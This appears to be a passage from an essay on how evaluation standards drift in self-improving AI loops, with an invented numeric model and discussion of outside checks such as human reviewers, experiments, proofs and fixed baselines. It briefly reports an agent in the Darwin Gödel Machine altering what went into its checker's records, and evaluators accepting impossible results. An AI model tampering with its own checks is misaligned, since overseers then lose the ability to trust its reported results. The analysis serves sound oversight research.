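The following numbers are invented to show how outside judgement can slow or stop such a process. Suppose that a standard lies somewhere between 0, which is what the retained variants favour, and 1, which is what people outside the loop want. In each round it moves 30% of the way towards 0, because the judge learns from retained variants. It also moves 10% of the way towards 1, because people correct some of its verdicts. If the standard is now *S*, the next one is

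*S* − 0.3*S* + 0.1(1 − *S*) = 0.6*S* + 0.1.

The standard stops changing when *S* = 0.6*S* + 0.1, which gives *S* = 0.25. Without the outside pull, each round multiplies the standard by 0.7, so it approaches 0. The table also includes a third case, in which people get used to what the loop produces and their own judgement moves 5% of the way towards the current standard each round.

| Round | Standard with no outside pull | Standard when people's judgement stays at 1 | Standard when people adapt | People's judgement when they adapt |
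|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

All three cases look the same after one round, so a short trial would not distinguish them. Constant human correction stops the drift, but only after the standard has moved three quarters of the way to what the variants favour. Where it settles depends on the ratio of the two pulls. To keep the standard at 0.9 with the same human effort, the team would have to reduce the inside pull from 30% to about 1.1%.

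If people correct the standard only every tenth round, it falls from about 0.10 just after a correction to 0.004 just before the next. Running the loop ten times as fast with the same number of human reviews causes the same problem, even if each review is as good as before.

When people adapt, no balance exists above 0. After 50 rounds they would largely approve of a standard they would have rejected at the start. Real standards have more than one dimension, and retained variants may sometimes favour something better than people first wanted, so the numbers can't show whether a particular change is bad. They show only that agreement between a standard and its supervisors is weak evidence if the loop has influenced both.

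### Telling correction from drift

A revision to the standards is a correction only if evidence that the loop did not produce could have counted against it, and if the team was willing to drop the revision if that happened.

Suppose a judge trained on retained models starts to count vague answers as honest, and the loop adopts this rule because it raises the scores of methods already in the database. This is drift, because nothing outside the loop could have stopped it. Now suppose a team wants to penalise dodging. It shows 200 dodged answers to people who have never seen the loop's results and asks whether the answers would have misled them. If the team will adopt the penalty only when most of these people say yes, the change can be a correction. The first change might still be an improvement by luck, and the second might be a mistake if the 200 answers were untypical, but the outside check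 gives some reason to trust the second.

By this test, when scientists accepted hypotheses about hidden causes, they did more than change the rules for convenience, because the new method later helped to defeat Le Sage's theory as well as protecting it. The method required a theory's consequences to fit the facts. In the 1870s, James Clerk Maxwell pointed out that particles striking matter hard enough to cause gravity should also heat it enormously, which does not happen.

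The AI systems pass the test for some changes and not for others. In one run of *Hyperagents*, an agent revised its instructions for reviewing papers, and its accuracy fell from 61% to 52% because it accepted nearly everything. The agent described this in its notes as an over-correction and tightened its criteria again. Conference decisions from outside the loop had revealed the mistake. In the self-rewarding system, human rankings could show whether the judge was getting worse, but they were used to measure the judge, not to decide whether to keep it.

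### Can people provide the outside check?

Only people can say whether evasion matters to them, but they can act as a check only if they are free to disagree and can find out what happened. In *Evolution and Cognition*, Campbell describes the biologist A. D. Darbishire, who around 1910 belonged to a group that opposed Mendel's theory of heredity. William Bateson, who defended the theory, questioned Darbishire closely about his data. Darbishire admitted in print that he had been trying to refute Mendel at all costs, and changed sides. Campbell credits the data, but also a scientific community in which an opponent could question Darbishire, and Darbishire could change his mind without losing his job.

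Campbell suggested asking scientists about their publications, "If you are wrong about this, who will notice?" A team could ask the same about each change to an evaluator. If only people who have spent months looking at the loop's output would notice, they may have adapted to it. Reviewers new to the project avoid this problem but know less about how a method can fail. A different LLM is a weaker substitute, because models from different companies can share mistakes.

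### Can experiments?

Campbell compared experiments to a ritual of caribou hunters, who roasted a shoulder blade and chose their direction from the cracks. This kept their own hunches from deciding where they hunted and sent them to places they would not otherwise have tried. Scientists likewise set up an experiment and hope for a certain result, but do not control the outcome. Campbell contrasted this with ancient Egyptian statues that seemed to speak, but whose words came from a priest through a hidden tube.

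An outside check must be independent of the loop and must also respond to what it is meant to check. Cracks in a bone used to decide where to hunt caribou meet only the first condition, because they don't depend on where the caribou are. The checker in the Darwin Gödel Machine was supposed to meet both, but it was no longer fully independent once an agent had changed what went into the records.

A successful prediction is more convincing when the person who made it has no other influence. In the seventeenth century, according to Campbell, Chinese emperors replaced their well-connected court astronomers with Italians who had no social power but could predict eclipses. Researchers could try out a revised honesty test in a similar way. They could secretly train some small models to conceal certain facts and others to report them, then check whether the revised test distinguishes them better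 than the old one did. The loop would have no part in deciding which models were lying. But this would cover only the kinds of lie the researchers had thought of.

Any single experiment also depends on assumptions that may be wrong. Campbell proposed combining experiments with different weaknesses. For example, physicists spent about ten years testing John Bell's theorem, which concerns whether hidden properties of particles could explain the predictions of quantum mechanics. Every experiment had some flaw, but together they ruled out enough alternatives to convince most of the physicists who had hoped for a different result.

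### Can proof?

A proof can count against a standard by showing that the standard accepts impossible results. When AlphaEvolve's graphs scored better than a proven minimum, the mathematicians replaced the evaluator. A proof can also support Laudan's first criticism by showing that an aim is impossible to achieve. In 1882, Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π is not the solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, so no ruler-and-compass construction can turn a circle into a square of equal area.

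The loop can safely write the proof itself if a separate checker with fixed rules has to accept it. But a proof can't show that a standard is worth having. Even Schmidhuber's machine would need a formal statement of what counts as a benefit before it could prove that a change was beneficial, and no proof from that statement could show that the statement described what people wanted.

### Keeping an old standard for comparison

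An outside check can also miss drift if each new standard has to match only the one before it. Suppose a self-rewarding model's judge agrees with people in 80% of cases, and that agreement falls by one percentage point each round. A team that tests it on 500 fresh human comparisons per round will see the figure vary by about 1.8 points by chance, so it could accept every new judge as no worse than the last. After ten rounds, agreement would have fallen to 70%. Comparing each new judge with the first one would make the loss easy to see.

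The first judge may have been wrong, and people may have good reasons to change their minds about what they want. In either case, the team can replace the old comparisons with new ones, preferably from people who have not been using the loop's models.
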